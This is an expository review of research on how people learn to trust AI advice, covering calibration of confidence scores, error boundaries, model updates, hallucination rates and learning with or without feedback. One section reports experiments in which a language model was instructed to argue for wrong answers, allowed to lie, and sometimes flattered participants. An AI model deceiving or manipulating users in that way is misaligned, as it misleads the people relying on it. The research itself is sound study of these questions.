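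Participants became more likely to delegate only gradually as their belief in the AI's accuracy rose. If they had gone only by whether they thought the AI or themselves more accurate, they would have switched as soon as one rating passed the other. By the same estimates, someone with an even chance of delegating would have about a 64% chance if their belief in the AI were 30 points higher. This may be partly because participants saw the particular problem and the AI's answer to it, which could outweigh any general view of its accuracy. Imprecise reports of belief would also make the link between belief and delegation look weaker than it is.

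Knowing the average may not do much to change how people use individual pieces of advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. In each of 160 rounds, participants stated a probability, saw an AI's recommendation and stated a probability again. Recommendations that confirmed a confident first judgement hardly moved them, while recommendations that contradicted one moved them most. The researchers told about half the participants how accurate the AI was, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. The same patterns appeared in both groups. (These were beliefs about the photographs, so this is a different sort of stubbornness from the unmoving reports about an AI's accuracy.)

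People can also come to rely more on an AI over time and still rely on it too little. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (*Journal of Management Studies*, 2025), Lee, Cho and colleagues report six studies of corporate credit rating, each with three sessions. Participants estimated a company's credit rating, saw the estimate of an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their own. Reliance on the AI grew over the 30 rounds and accuracy improved, according to *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the same journal. Yet most final answers lay between the person's first estimate and the AI's. When the two were far apart, people were more likely to revise, but they moved a smaller share of the way toward the AI's estimate.

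Participants also learned about credit rating itself. Their first estimates, made before they saw the advice, moved closer to the AI's. So people can come to agree with an AI more often because they have picked up its way of judging, not only because they trust it more. This shift was weaker when participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year, which gave them another starting point. But they were more willing to move towards the AI's estimate when the previous year's rating was close to it.

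Staying partly anchored to one's own estimate can be reasonable, because if a person's errors and the AI's are independent, a mixture of the two estimates is better than either. When the person's typical error is twice the AI's, the best mixture gives the AI a weight of four-fifths and the person one-fifth. But the participants seem to have stopped short of the best mixture, since those who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, an earlier conference version of the research, Lee, Woo and colleagues reported that 257 business students chose to revise their estimate in only 2,520 of 7,710 decisions, about a third.

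That version also suggests why learning was slow. The students rated 30 companies over about two months, but they saw their results only as a total after each session of ten and never learned which ratings had been wrong. They therefore had only three pieces of feedback to help them decide whether to trust the AI's estimates over their own.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

An AI model that can correct grammar can usually plan a trip too, so a user who has seen it do one task must decide how well to expect it to do the other. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants whose belief in the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief three to four points higher. The researchers call this an error because, by their standard, a rational person would start afresh when the tasks were unrelated and the AI's accuracy differed between them.

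Expecting users to reset their trust completely when the task changes seems too strict. Suppose half of all AI systems are right 80% of the time on both grammar and travel, and the other half are right 50% of the time on both. Before using a system, a user should expect it to be right 65% of the time on travel. If it then gets nine of ten grammar problems right, it is almost certainly in the 80% group, and the user should now expect about 79% on travel. Going back to 65% would ignore the grammar results. A full reset is right only if a system's accuracy on one task doesn't help predict its accuracy on the other.

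How much a user should carry over from one task to another depends on how strongly accuracy on the two tasks is correlated across AI systems. If the correlation is 0.3 and accuracy varies about equally on both tasks, the best linear forecast of accuracy on the second task moves three points for every ten-point difference on the first. The participants' carry-over would be about right in that case, and too large if the correlation were close to zero. In the experiment it was misleading, because the researchers had fixed the three accuracies at 30%, 60% and 90%, so an AI that had done very well in one task had to do worse in the next. But the participants could not have known this, so their carry-over is not an error by the standard of Hullman and colleagues.

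How much carried over between tasks is also uncertain, because some people may expect a lot of AI in every task. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general trust in automation had initial beliefs that were about eight points higher, and people who knew more about AI were also more optimistic. Such people would give high numbers at the end of one task and the start of the next even if they had learned nothing from the first. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points for every ten and was no longer statistically significant.

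That comparison probably errs in the other direction. Each person supplied only two transitions, from the first task to the second and from the second to the third. Someone who happened to start the second task with a high belief would tend to finish it with a high one, but their starting belief would also rise less from the second task to the third. This lowers the estimate of carry-over even where carry-over is real.

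The order of the tasks provides better evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random, so it was unrelated to anyone's general optimism. People began a task with higher beliefs about the AI when it had done better in the previous task, by about 0.9 points for every ten points of accuracy. Coming from the 90% task instead of the 30% task would thus raise the starting belief by about five points. The kind of task may also have mattered, since the AI was always worst at grammar and best at images. Still, the result suggests that experience carries over, though by less than one might think from the headline figure.

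A wrong starting belief does the most harm when the new task gives the user little evidence to correct it. If a user with S = 10 can check the answers and starts with an expectation 20 points too high, that expectation should be 10 points too high after 10 answers and 2 points too high after 90. A user who updates at half the ideal rate will take longer to correct the error, and one who plans a single trip may never discover it.

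## Learning when the AI is right, and relearning when it changes

As the earlier example of 100 questions showed, a person who knows only an AI's average accuracy can at best match whichever of the two is more accurate. To do better than both, the person also has to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Repeated use can teach this too, because a user who sees several mistakes may notice that they have something in common.

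Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game to study how people learn when an AI is right. Players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting right advice earns four cents and accepting wrong advice costs 16. Players can instead press a "compute" button, which always gives the right label but earns nothing. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts its advice will earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per round, the same as a player who always presses "compute", so knowing only Marvin's average accuracy doesn't help. A player who knows exactly when Marvin errs will average 3.2 cents per round by pressing "compute" only in those rounds.

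### Error boundaries

Bansal and colleagues call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The user's mental model is their idea of where that boundary lies, described using features they can see. For instance, Marvin might get every small circle wrong and everything else right.

One player's record shows how the player learned such a boundary. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its advice on small blue ones. The player lost more money and worked out only after about 45 rounds that colour didn't matter. Until then, the player's mental model of Marvin's errors was too narrow, which led to over-reliance. If the player had concluded that Marvin erred on all small shapes, the model would have been too broad and the player would have rejected good advice.

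Players did better when a single rule described the errors ("red squares") than when two rules were needed ("red squares and small circles"). They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more rules to consider. Players improved with practice if Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, even when it was right on some of those objects. But when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of players choosing the best action stayed close to 50%.

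The payoffs may partly explain that last result. Outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice now earned only one cent on average instead of four, and about one round in seven brought a 16-cent loss. Players therefore had less to gain from learning the boundary, which was also harder to see. The results may also overstate people's ability to learn, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove those who weren't trying, and probably also removed some who tried and failed.

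Outside the game, errors that follow a rule can still look random to the user. A doctor may know that a patient skips their medication, while the AI has only the test results. If the AI fails on patients whose results are odd in a way the doctor never sees, the doctor can't learn the boundary, however long they use the system. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so it is hard to say how often real boundaries are simple enough to learn.

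### Learning to read a confidence score

Users may not need to work out for themselves when the AI is right if it reports its confidence in each answer. But they do need to learn what the reported figure means, since many AI systems are overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers tested whether people can learn this.

Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for a second, saw the AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. They immediately found out whether they were correct. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so anyone who knew only this average would have scored 50%. Someone who interpreted the confidence scores perfectly would have scored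 about 97%.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People coped well with an AI that was consistently too confident or too cautious. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. People had much more trouble when the signal was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of the participants in that condition as non-learners because they scored no more than 60% over the last 20 trials. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% were non-learners.

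The average of 69% probably describes few people in the reversed condition. If the non-learners were at chance, the others must have averaged about 84%, nearly as high as people with an ordinary signal. But the 60% cutoff separates learners from non-learners only roughly. Over 20 trials, about 13% of people who were guessing would pass it by luck, and about 23% of people with a true accuracy of 70% would miss it.

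### How the model of learning works

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The model assumes that people translate the AI's stated confidence into a perceived accuracy as follows:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

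Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in all the AI's answers, and w is sensitivity to the confidence score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with a negative w believes an answer less when the AI is more confident in it. The researchers estimated that people started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so they thought an answer given with 50% confidence was about 65% likely to be right.

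After each trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the accuracy they expected, and adjusts both numbers:

prediction error = outcome − perceived accuracy

new b = b + learning rate for b × prediction error

new w = w + learning rate for w × prediction error × log-odds of stated confidence

Suppose the overconfident AI gives an answer with 90% confidence. A person with the average starting values has log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, a perceived accuracy of 89%. The answer is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.89. The estimated learning rates after a wrong answer in this condition were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls by 0.41 and w by 0.10. Then the AI gives another answer with 90% confidence and is right. The estimated learning rates after a right answer were 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w, so w rises more than b.

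| | b | w | Perceived accuracy at 90% confidence | Perceived accuracy at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.69 | 89% | 65% |
| After a wrong answer at 90% | 0.19 | 0.59 | 82% | 55% |
| After a right answer at 90% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 88% | 56% |

After one failure and one success, the person trusts answers the AI gives with 90% confidence about as much as before, but trusts those it gives with 50% confidence nine points less. This change is in the right direction, since this AI was usually wrong when it gave 50%. A person who tracked only the AI's average accuracy would have learned from the same two trials that it is right about half the time, but not which answers are more likely to be right.

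In this condition, b had fallen to about −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8 by the last trial. Someone with those values would accept answers given with more than about 66% confidence, whereas the best cut-off was 75%. So people seem to have corrected for most, but not all, of the overconfidence.

The model matched participants' choices on 75% of trials, but it does less to explain why some people failed to learn the reversed signal. Learners had much higher learning rates for w than non-learners (0.50 against 0.015 after a wrong answer), but the researchers estimated these rates from the same choices they used to sort people into the two groups. A person whose choices hardly change will get a low learning rate whatever the cause. The non-learners ended with an average w of about zero, so on average they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a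 bad one.

The experiment made learning easy by giving immediate feedback and using scores that separated right answers from wrong ones far more cleanly than most real systems' scores probably do. But participants couldn't check an answer against their own knowledge, which made learning harder than in ordinary use. The experiment lasted about nine minutes, so it can't show whether people would still remember the next day what they had learned.

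### When the confidence label misleads

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people did much worse with an unreliable signal. The 184 participants tried 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After giving a first answer, they saw the AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), misleading on seven, and medium on the other five.

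Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice on puzzles with helpful labels, but by only two points on those with misleading labels. Of the people who started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one, most corrected their answer when the label was high, but most still gave a wrong answer when it was low.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the label was misleading, partly because they rated the advice as slightly less useful on those puzzles (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale). That difference is small, and the two ratings come from different sets of puzzles. The accuracy results could also arise without any such sense, because someone who simply follows high-confidence answers and ignores low-confidence ones will gain from helpful labels and not from misleading ones.

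The published procedure mentions no feedback after the puzzles. Participants could check the labels only against their own reasoning, and people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided. Still, feedback may not explain why people learned in one experiment and were misled in the other. The label was helpful on only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, so feedback could have taught participants little except to ignore the labels. They would then have done well to follow the AI unless they were fairly sure of their own answer, since the AI was right about twice as often as people working alone.

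The order of the puzzles may have made this harder to discover. The researchers kept wrong answers and misleading labels out of the first three puzzles to avoid making people distrust the AI, so the labels looked reliable at the start.

### Updates that break what people have learned

So far the AI has stayed the same while people learned about it. But developers update their systems, and a more accurate version can lead to worse decisions. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

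Suppose that the old version makes 50 errors per 1,000 patients, none of them on the elderly, and the new one makes 20, all on the elderly. The doctor checks every recommendation except those for elderly patients, and catches every error in the ones she checks. No errors get past her with the old version, but 20 do with the new one. For a colleague who accepts every recommendation, errors fall from 50 to 20. The update therefore helps the colleague, who had learned nothing about the old version, but harms the doctor, who had learned exactly which patients she could trust it on.

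Bansal and colleagues tested this with the assembly-line game. Players completed 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, Marvin now made errors on only some of the objects it had got wrong before, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and their results improved. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. These players did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new error boundary. Their results later steadied, but they got feedback after every round. A doctor who hears weeks later whether a patient came back would need much longer to adjust.

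The researchers propose a compatibility score for updates:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the hospital example, the score is 930 ÷ 950, or about 98%, even though the doctor misses every new error. A high score doesn't make an update safe, because the score depends only on how many new errors there are, not on whether they fall where users have stopped checking.

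Compatibility scores can also be much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital on 200 examples, then trained new versions on 5,000. The new versions all performed better overall, but their average compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Penalizing the new versions during training for errors on cases the old version got right made them more compatible. Some of this improvement was possible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

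Today's language models also improve unevenly. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and found that it scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index, but 14 points lower on a question-answering test for coding agents, where it was more likely to leave out key facts (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A programmer who had learned to treat the older model's answers as complete would have to check the new model's answers for gaps.

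### When the advice gets worse and then better

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) changed an AI's accuracy without telling participants. Across four experiments, 131 people sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They did this alone in one session and with scripted AI advice in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 trials. Its accuracy then dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 trials, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

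A change like this is hard for anyone who learns by averaging. A person who weighted every past answer equally would have estimated the AI's accuracy at about 75% at the end of the bad stretch, when it was really 45%.

The procedure describes no feedback during the advice trials, but participants knew something about the task and could spot some errors themselves. When the advice contradicted the answer they had given in the first session, they took it in 74% of cases where it was right and 35% where it was wrong. (Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the advice, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.)

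The researchers measured performance with d′, which shows how well someone tells two categories apart and is 0 for guessing. Participants averaged 0.95 alone, about 2.0 with good advice and 1.3 to 1.4 during the bad stretch, when the advice was right 60% of the time on average. That advice was probably worse than their own judgement, because a d′ of 0.95 corresponds to roughly 68% right answers. They still did better with it than they had alone, so they must have chosen fairly well which recommendations to follow, or improved at the task with practice.

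Once the advice improved, d′ returned to about 2.0, so the errors don't seem to have put people off using good advice. Participants also rated their trust five times, and according to the paper's discussion, these ratings fell only after accuracy had dropped well below 75%, and then did not recover. But the paper is inconsistent about whether trust rose or fell. According to the abstract, it rose after the advice got worse, and the positive coefficient in the results would ordinarily mean the same. The text of the results describes a fall, as does Peters in *AI study shows*, a Paderborn University press release. A fall is more plausible and is evidently what the researchers meant, but the trust result is weaker evidence than the performance result until someone resolves the inconsistency.

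Peters and Scharlau also told about half the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This did not help overall, as the AI's advice raised d′ by 0.85 in this group and by 0.89 in the other, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The cautious group benefited slightly less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to establish. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit from the instruction. A general warning gives people no information about which answers to doubt, though these results don't establish that scepticism harms their decisions.

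Warnings may still affect what people learn from a faulty AI. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images of cells with an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of image. People who had been warned misclassified 32% of these images in the first phase and 15% in the second, compared with 35% and 24% for people who had not been warned. People who never had the AI misclassified only 4% and 6%.

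### A lesson about one model may not hold for the next

Users benefit from learning whether a language model admits when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the right answer.

The rate varies widely between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor as OpenAI's top model, GPT-6 Astra. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate was only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon but rose to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon a few weeks later, the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the overall index, so a model can become more capable and more likely to guess.

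Suppose a user asks 100 factual questions and each model can answer 70 of them correctly.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Share of answers given that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1 | 29 | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 3 | 27 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 15 | 15 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 18 | 12 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 28 | 2 | 72% |

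Someone who has used Argon for a while could reasonably learn that when it answers, it is almost certainly right. If they applied the same rule to GPT-6.2 Astra, they would accept 18 wrong answers in every 100 questions. The models also differ in how much they know, and everyday questions are probably easier than those in the test, so the gap in ordinary use may be smaller. The November figures come from a revised version of the test, which may explain part of the rise from 51% to 59%.

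In this example, a user who switches from Argon to GPT-6.2 Astra would see 12 admissions of ignorance instead of 29. Unless they check the extra answers, the new model will seem to know more.

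## Learning with and without being told the right answer

In most experiments where people learned how accurate an AI was, researchers showed them the right answer after every decision. Ordinary users rarely get that feedback, and may or may not learn from repeated use alone. The fullest evidence on this comes from four experiments that Jones and colleagues published in November 2026.

### Five conversations with one adviser

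Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Intuition is a poor guide to many of these questions. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19% of people in a preliminary study got this right.

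Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. These conversations covered the two right answers and the two wrong answers that the participant had been most confident in. The AI agreed with the participant in two of them and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed.

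The main measure was "persuader success", the share of participants who chose the AI's answer after talking to it. Some people would have changed their answer anyway, so the researchers compared the result with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

Someone with 0% confidence is guessing and would pick the other option half the time. In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant had been very unsure about. Average confidence in Experiment 1 was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40% for picking the other option. In Experiment 3, the final question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI always argued for a wrong answer and the baseline was only about 3%.

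Participants in Experiment 1 saw the right answer after every conversation, and those in Experiment 2 never did. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or receive only a hint. The table shows persuaders' success in the final conversation.

| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | AI right in all four earlier conversations | AI right in two | AI right in none |
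|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an AI that had been wrong four times than on one that had always been right. Without feedback, they relied on both about equally. The results of Experiment 2 were all close to 90%, which left little room for a good record to raise them. Experiment 3 left plenty of room, but without feedback people relied slightly more on the AI that had been wrong, a difference small enough to be chance.

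Feedback did not protect people completely. In Experiment 1, 61% accepted the answer of an AI that they had just seen fail four times. This is not necessarily foolish, since someone who started with a firm belief in the AI could still think it slightly better than their own guess. And after four right answers from the AI, 96% of the participants who had the final question right switched to the AI's wrong answer.

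### Reliance began high

Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and to rely on the AI more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4 they tested this with adults recruited online and a newer model, GPT-5. When the AI disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% adopted its answer, although it had no track record yet. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. After two right and two wrong, it was 55%. The researchers conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost on evidence of error, more than it is earned. (What they measured here was reliance.)

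Experiment 3 complicates that conclusion. An AI that had been right four times persuaded 67% of the participants who got feedback but only 38% of those who didn't. With roughly 50 people in each group, the 29-point gap is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that confirmed successes can raise reliance when people begin with a strong view of their own. The feedback may also have reasonably made participants less sure of their own fifth answer, because it showed them that two of the four answers they had been surest of were wrong, and that they had been wrong whenever they disagreed with this AI.

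So the claim that people only lose trust holds best when they are unsure of the answer, where reliance has little room to grow. For such questions, a one-shot experiment may estimate later reliance fairly well if nobody corrects the AI, but overestimate it if somebody does.

### Conversations, bare hints and human advisers

Half the groups in Experiment 3 saw a hint instead of having a conversation. The hint was one message from the AI stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of participants in the final round, and hints persuaded 17%.

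The AI's record had a similar effect in both formats. When people got feedback, a good record instead of a bad one raised acceptance of hints from 6% to 25%, and persuasion in conversation from 21% to 67%. The increase in percentage points was larger for conversations, but the increases in odds were closer (about fivefold for hints and eightfold for conversations), and the main test found no reliable difference between them. People apparently learn how good a source is in much the same way whether or not it argues with them, and the arguments add to its persuasiveness. If so, researchers can learn a good deal about this process from experiments with simple advice, but such experiments can understate how much people rely on an assistant that can argue its case.

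In Experiment 4, some participants got advice from another participant instead of the AI. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. Having a perfect record rather than a mixed one raised the AI's success rate in the final conversation from 55% to 90%, but raised the human adviser's only from 45% to 51%.

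This does not show that people learn about AI systems faster than about human experts, because the human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers had assigned them. Even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One argued that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". When an adviser defends a right answer with a claim like that, people have little reason to trust the adviser's next answer.

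In the first three experiments, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted the AI adviser more, while those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did not. Participants also tended to give way more often when the AI's first message flattered them, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

### Noticing errors without acting on them

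Even without feedback, participants in Experiment 2 had some sense of how accurate the AI was. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often it had been wrong, they gave an average of 3.0 to the AI that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong. Yet they followed the two equally often in the final conversation.

They had also resisted the bad AI earlier. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the good AI. This difference was present in the first conversation, so it probably came from what participants knew about the question rather than from the AI's record. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

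However, the ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because participants gave them at the end and may have inferred that the AI was often wrong from how often they had rejected its answers. In Experiment 3, participants without feedback did not rate the bad AI as more often wrong, though they did rate it as more deceptive after conversations.

Even people who knew that the AI had failed couldn't tell why. Participants in Experiment 1 thought it about equally likely that the consistently wrong AI had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). It had in fact been instructed to mislead them. An honest mistake about physics gives people little reason to doubt the AI's advice on cooking, but deliberate deception should make them doubt everything it tells them.

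These experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways. The participants in the first three were students at one American university, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the model they talked to. Participants had only five short conversations, and nobody earned money for being right. Few real assistants are wrong every time or instructed to win the argument. A normal assistant might drop a wrong answer when the user objects, and even the AI advisers in these experiments abandoned 8% of the false positions they had been told to defend. The comparison between an AI that was always right and one that was right half the time is more realistic, and Experiment 2 found no difference there either when participants got no feedback.

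### What can stand in for feedback

Earlier research had given more hopeful results. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that advisers quickly acquire a reputation, and lose a good one more easily than they gain it. Jones and colleagues describe research in which Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the dates of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and gave them an adviser's estimate with a range around it. People could tell good advisers from bad ones even when they never learned the true dates.

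Yaniv and Kleinberger thought that people might judge advice in several ways without being told the right answer. If an adviser dates an event to between 1100 and 2020, the range is so wide that the adviser clearly has no idea. A date of 1450 for the US constitution is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States was founded. A good estimate, such as 1778, may remind people of something that confirms it. None of these clues works well with a two-option question, since neither option looks absurd. A fluent argument can also make a poor answer seem plausible.

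Professional knowledge can serve the same purpose. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right. They trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so they could partly recognise bad advice before being told.

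Participants still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, along with about 84% of the right ones. They made the correct decision in 66% of cases, compared with 48% for someone who accepted everything and 52% for someone who rejected everything. By then they had seen the results of earlier cases, and because every group got this feedback, the pilot can't separate what they already knew from what they learned from it. They also made each decision just before rating their trust, on the same screen, and may have chosen a rating to match it. This makes it more surprising that they often accepted recommendations they trusted less.

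### Agreement as a substitute

People can also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. This requires no specialist knowledge and works for any question on which they have an opinion. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why it can work. Suppose that a person is right with probability a on two-option questions, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

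agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an eight-point difference in agreement. If a gap of two standard errors counts as a real difference, the person would need roughly 300 questions with each adviser to tell them apart from agreement alone, but only about 40 if told the right answers. People who are guessing need good advice most, but they will agree with every adviser half the time and so learn nothing from agreement.

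Agreement is more useful when people are confident in their own answers. On questions where the same person is 95% likely to be right, they will agree with the two advisers 77% and 59% of the time, so agreement is nearly as informative as feedback. It therefore makes sense for people to give agreement more weight when they are sure of their answer. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

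In the experiment, 46 people each judged 500 times which of two boxes contained more dots. Four computer-controlled advisers took turns advising them, two of them right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how well people told the advisers apart, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

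One reason these participants learned and those of Jones and colleagues did not is probably that they met each adviser 100 times instead of five. Another is that Jones and colleagues had removed the clue, because their AI agreed with every participant on exactly two of the first four questions, whether it was always right or always wrong. Participants were also wrong about half of those questions, despite being very confident. The null result therefore applies most directly to subjects where people's firm intuitions are as likely to be wrong as right. This was nearly true of the study's questions, which participants got wrong 45% of the time even when they were at least 90% confident. On more familiar subjects, an AI that was always wrong would constantly contradict its users, and they would surely notice.

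### Why agreement can mislead

The formula assumes that the person and the adviser make independent errors. If an AI makes the same mistakes as a user who is right 70% of the time, it will agree with them on every question and be right on 70%. An independent AI that is right 80% of the time will agree with them on only 62%. A user who judges by agreement will therefore rate the first AI much higher, even though it is less accurate and can never correct them.

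Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, created almost this situation. They asked 301 people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each of the first 20 cases, most people in a pilot study had confidently made the same prediction. That majority was right on 14 cases and wrong on six. One version of the model matched the majority on all 20. Another matched it on eight, avoiding all six of the majority's mistakes but making six new ones. Both versions were right on 14 of the 20, and participants received no feedback.

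On the next ten cases, where all versions of the model gave identical advice, people who had used the agreeable version switched to its answer significantly more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models that could make up for them.

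In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases how accurate the model had been overall, either 50% or 80%. From then on, participants' reliance depended on that figure, and earlier agreement had no significant effect. This is encouraging, because an overall accuracy figure is much easier to supply than the right answer to every question. But it can't help people tell which answers are wrong, and it may not apply to the questions a given user asks.

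A third experiment suggests that people do more than count agreements. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about lowered people's reliance on it if they had agreed with it mainly on other cases they felt sure about, but made no difference if they had agreed mainly on cases they were unsure about. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat a confident disagreement as a sign of an obvious mistake, which would explain the drop in reliance better than the lack of one.

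Pescetelli and Yeung also varied accuracy and agreement independently, using advisers who were right 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time. Without feedback, people's ratings of the advisers' competence depended on agreement, not accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on how much the advice influenced them, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered more than agreement, but people still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

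In another of their experiments, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one tended to agree when participants were sure and another when they were unsure. Without feedback, participants rated the first adviser highest, but with feedback they preferred the second, whose agreement was more informative because it came when they were unsure.

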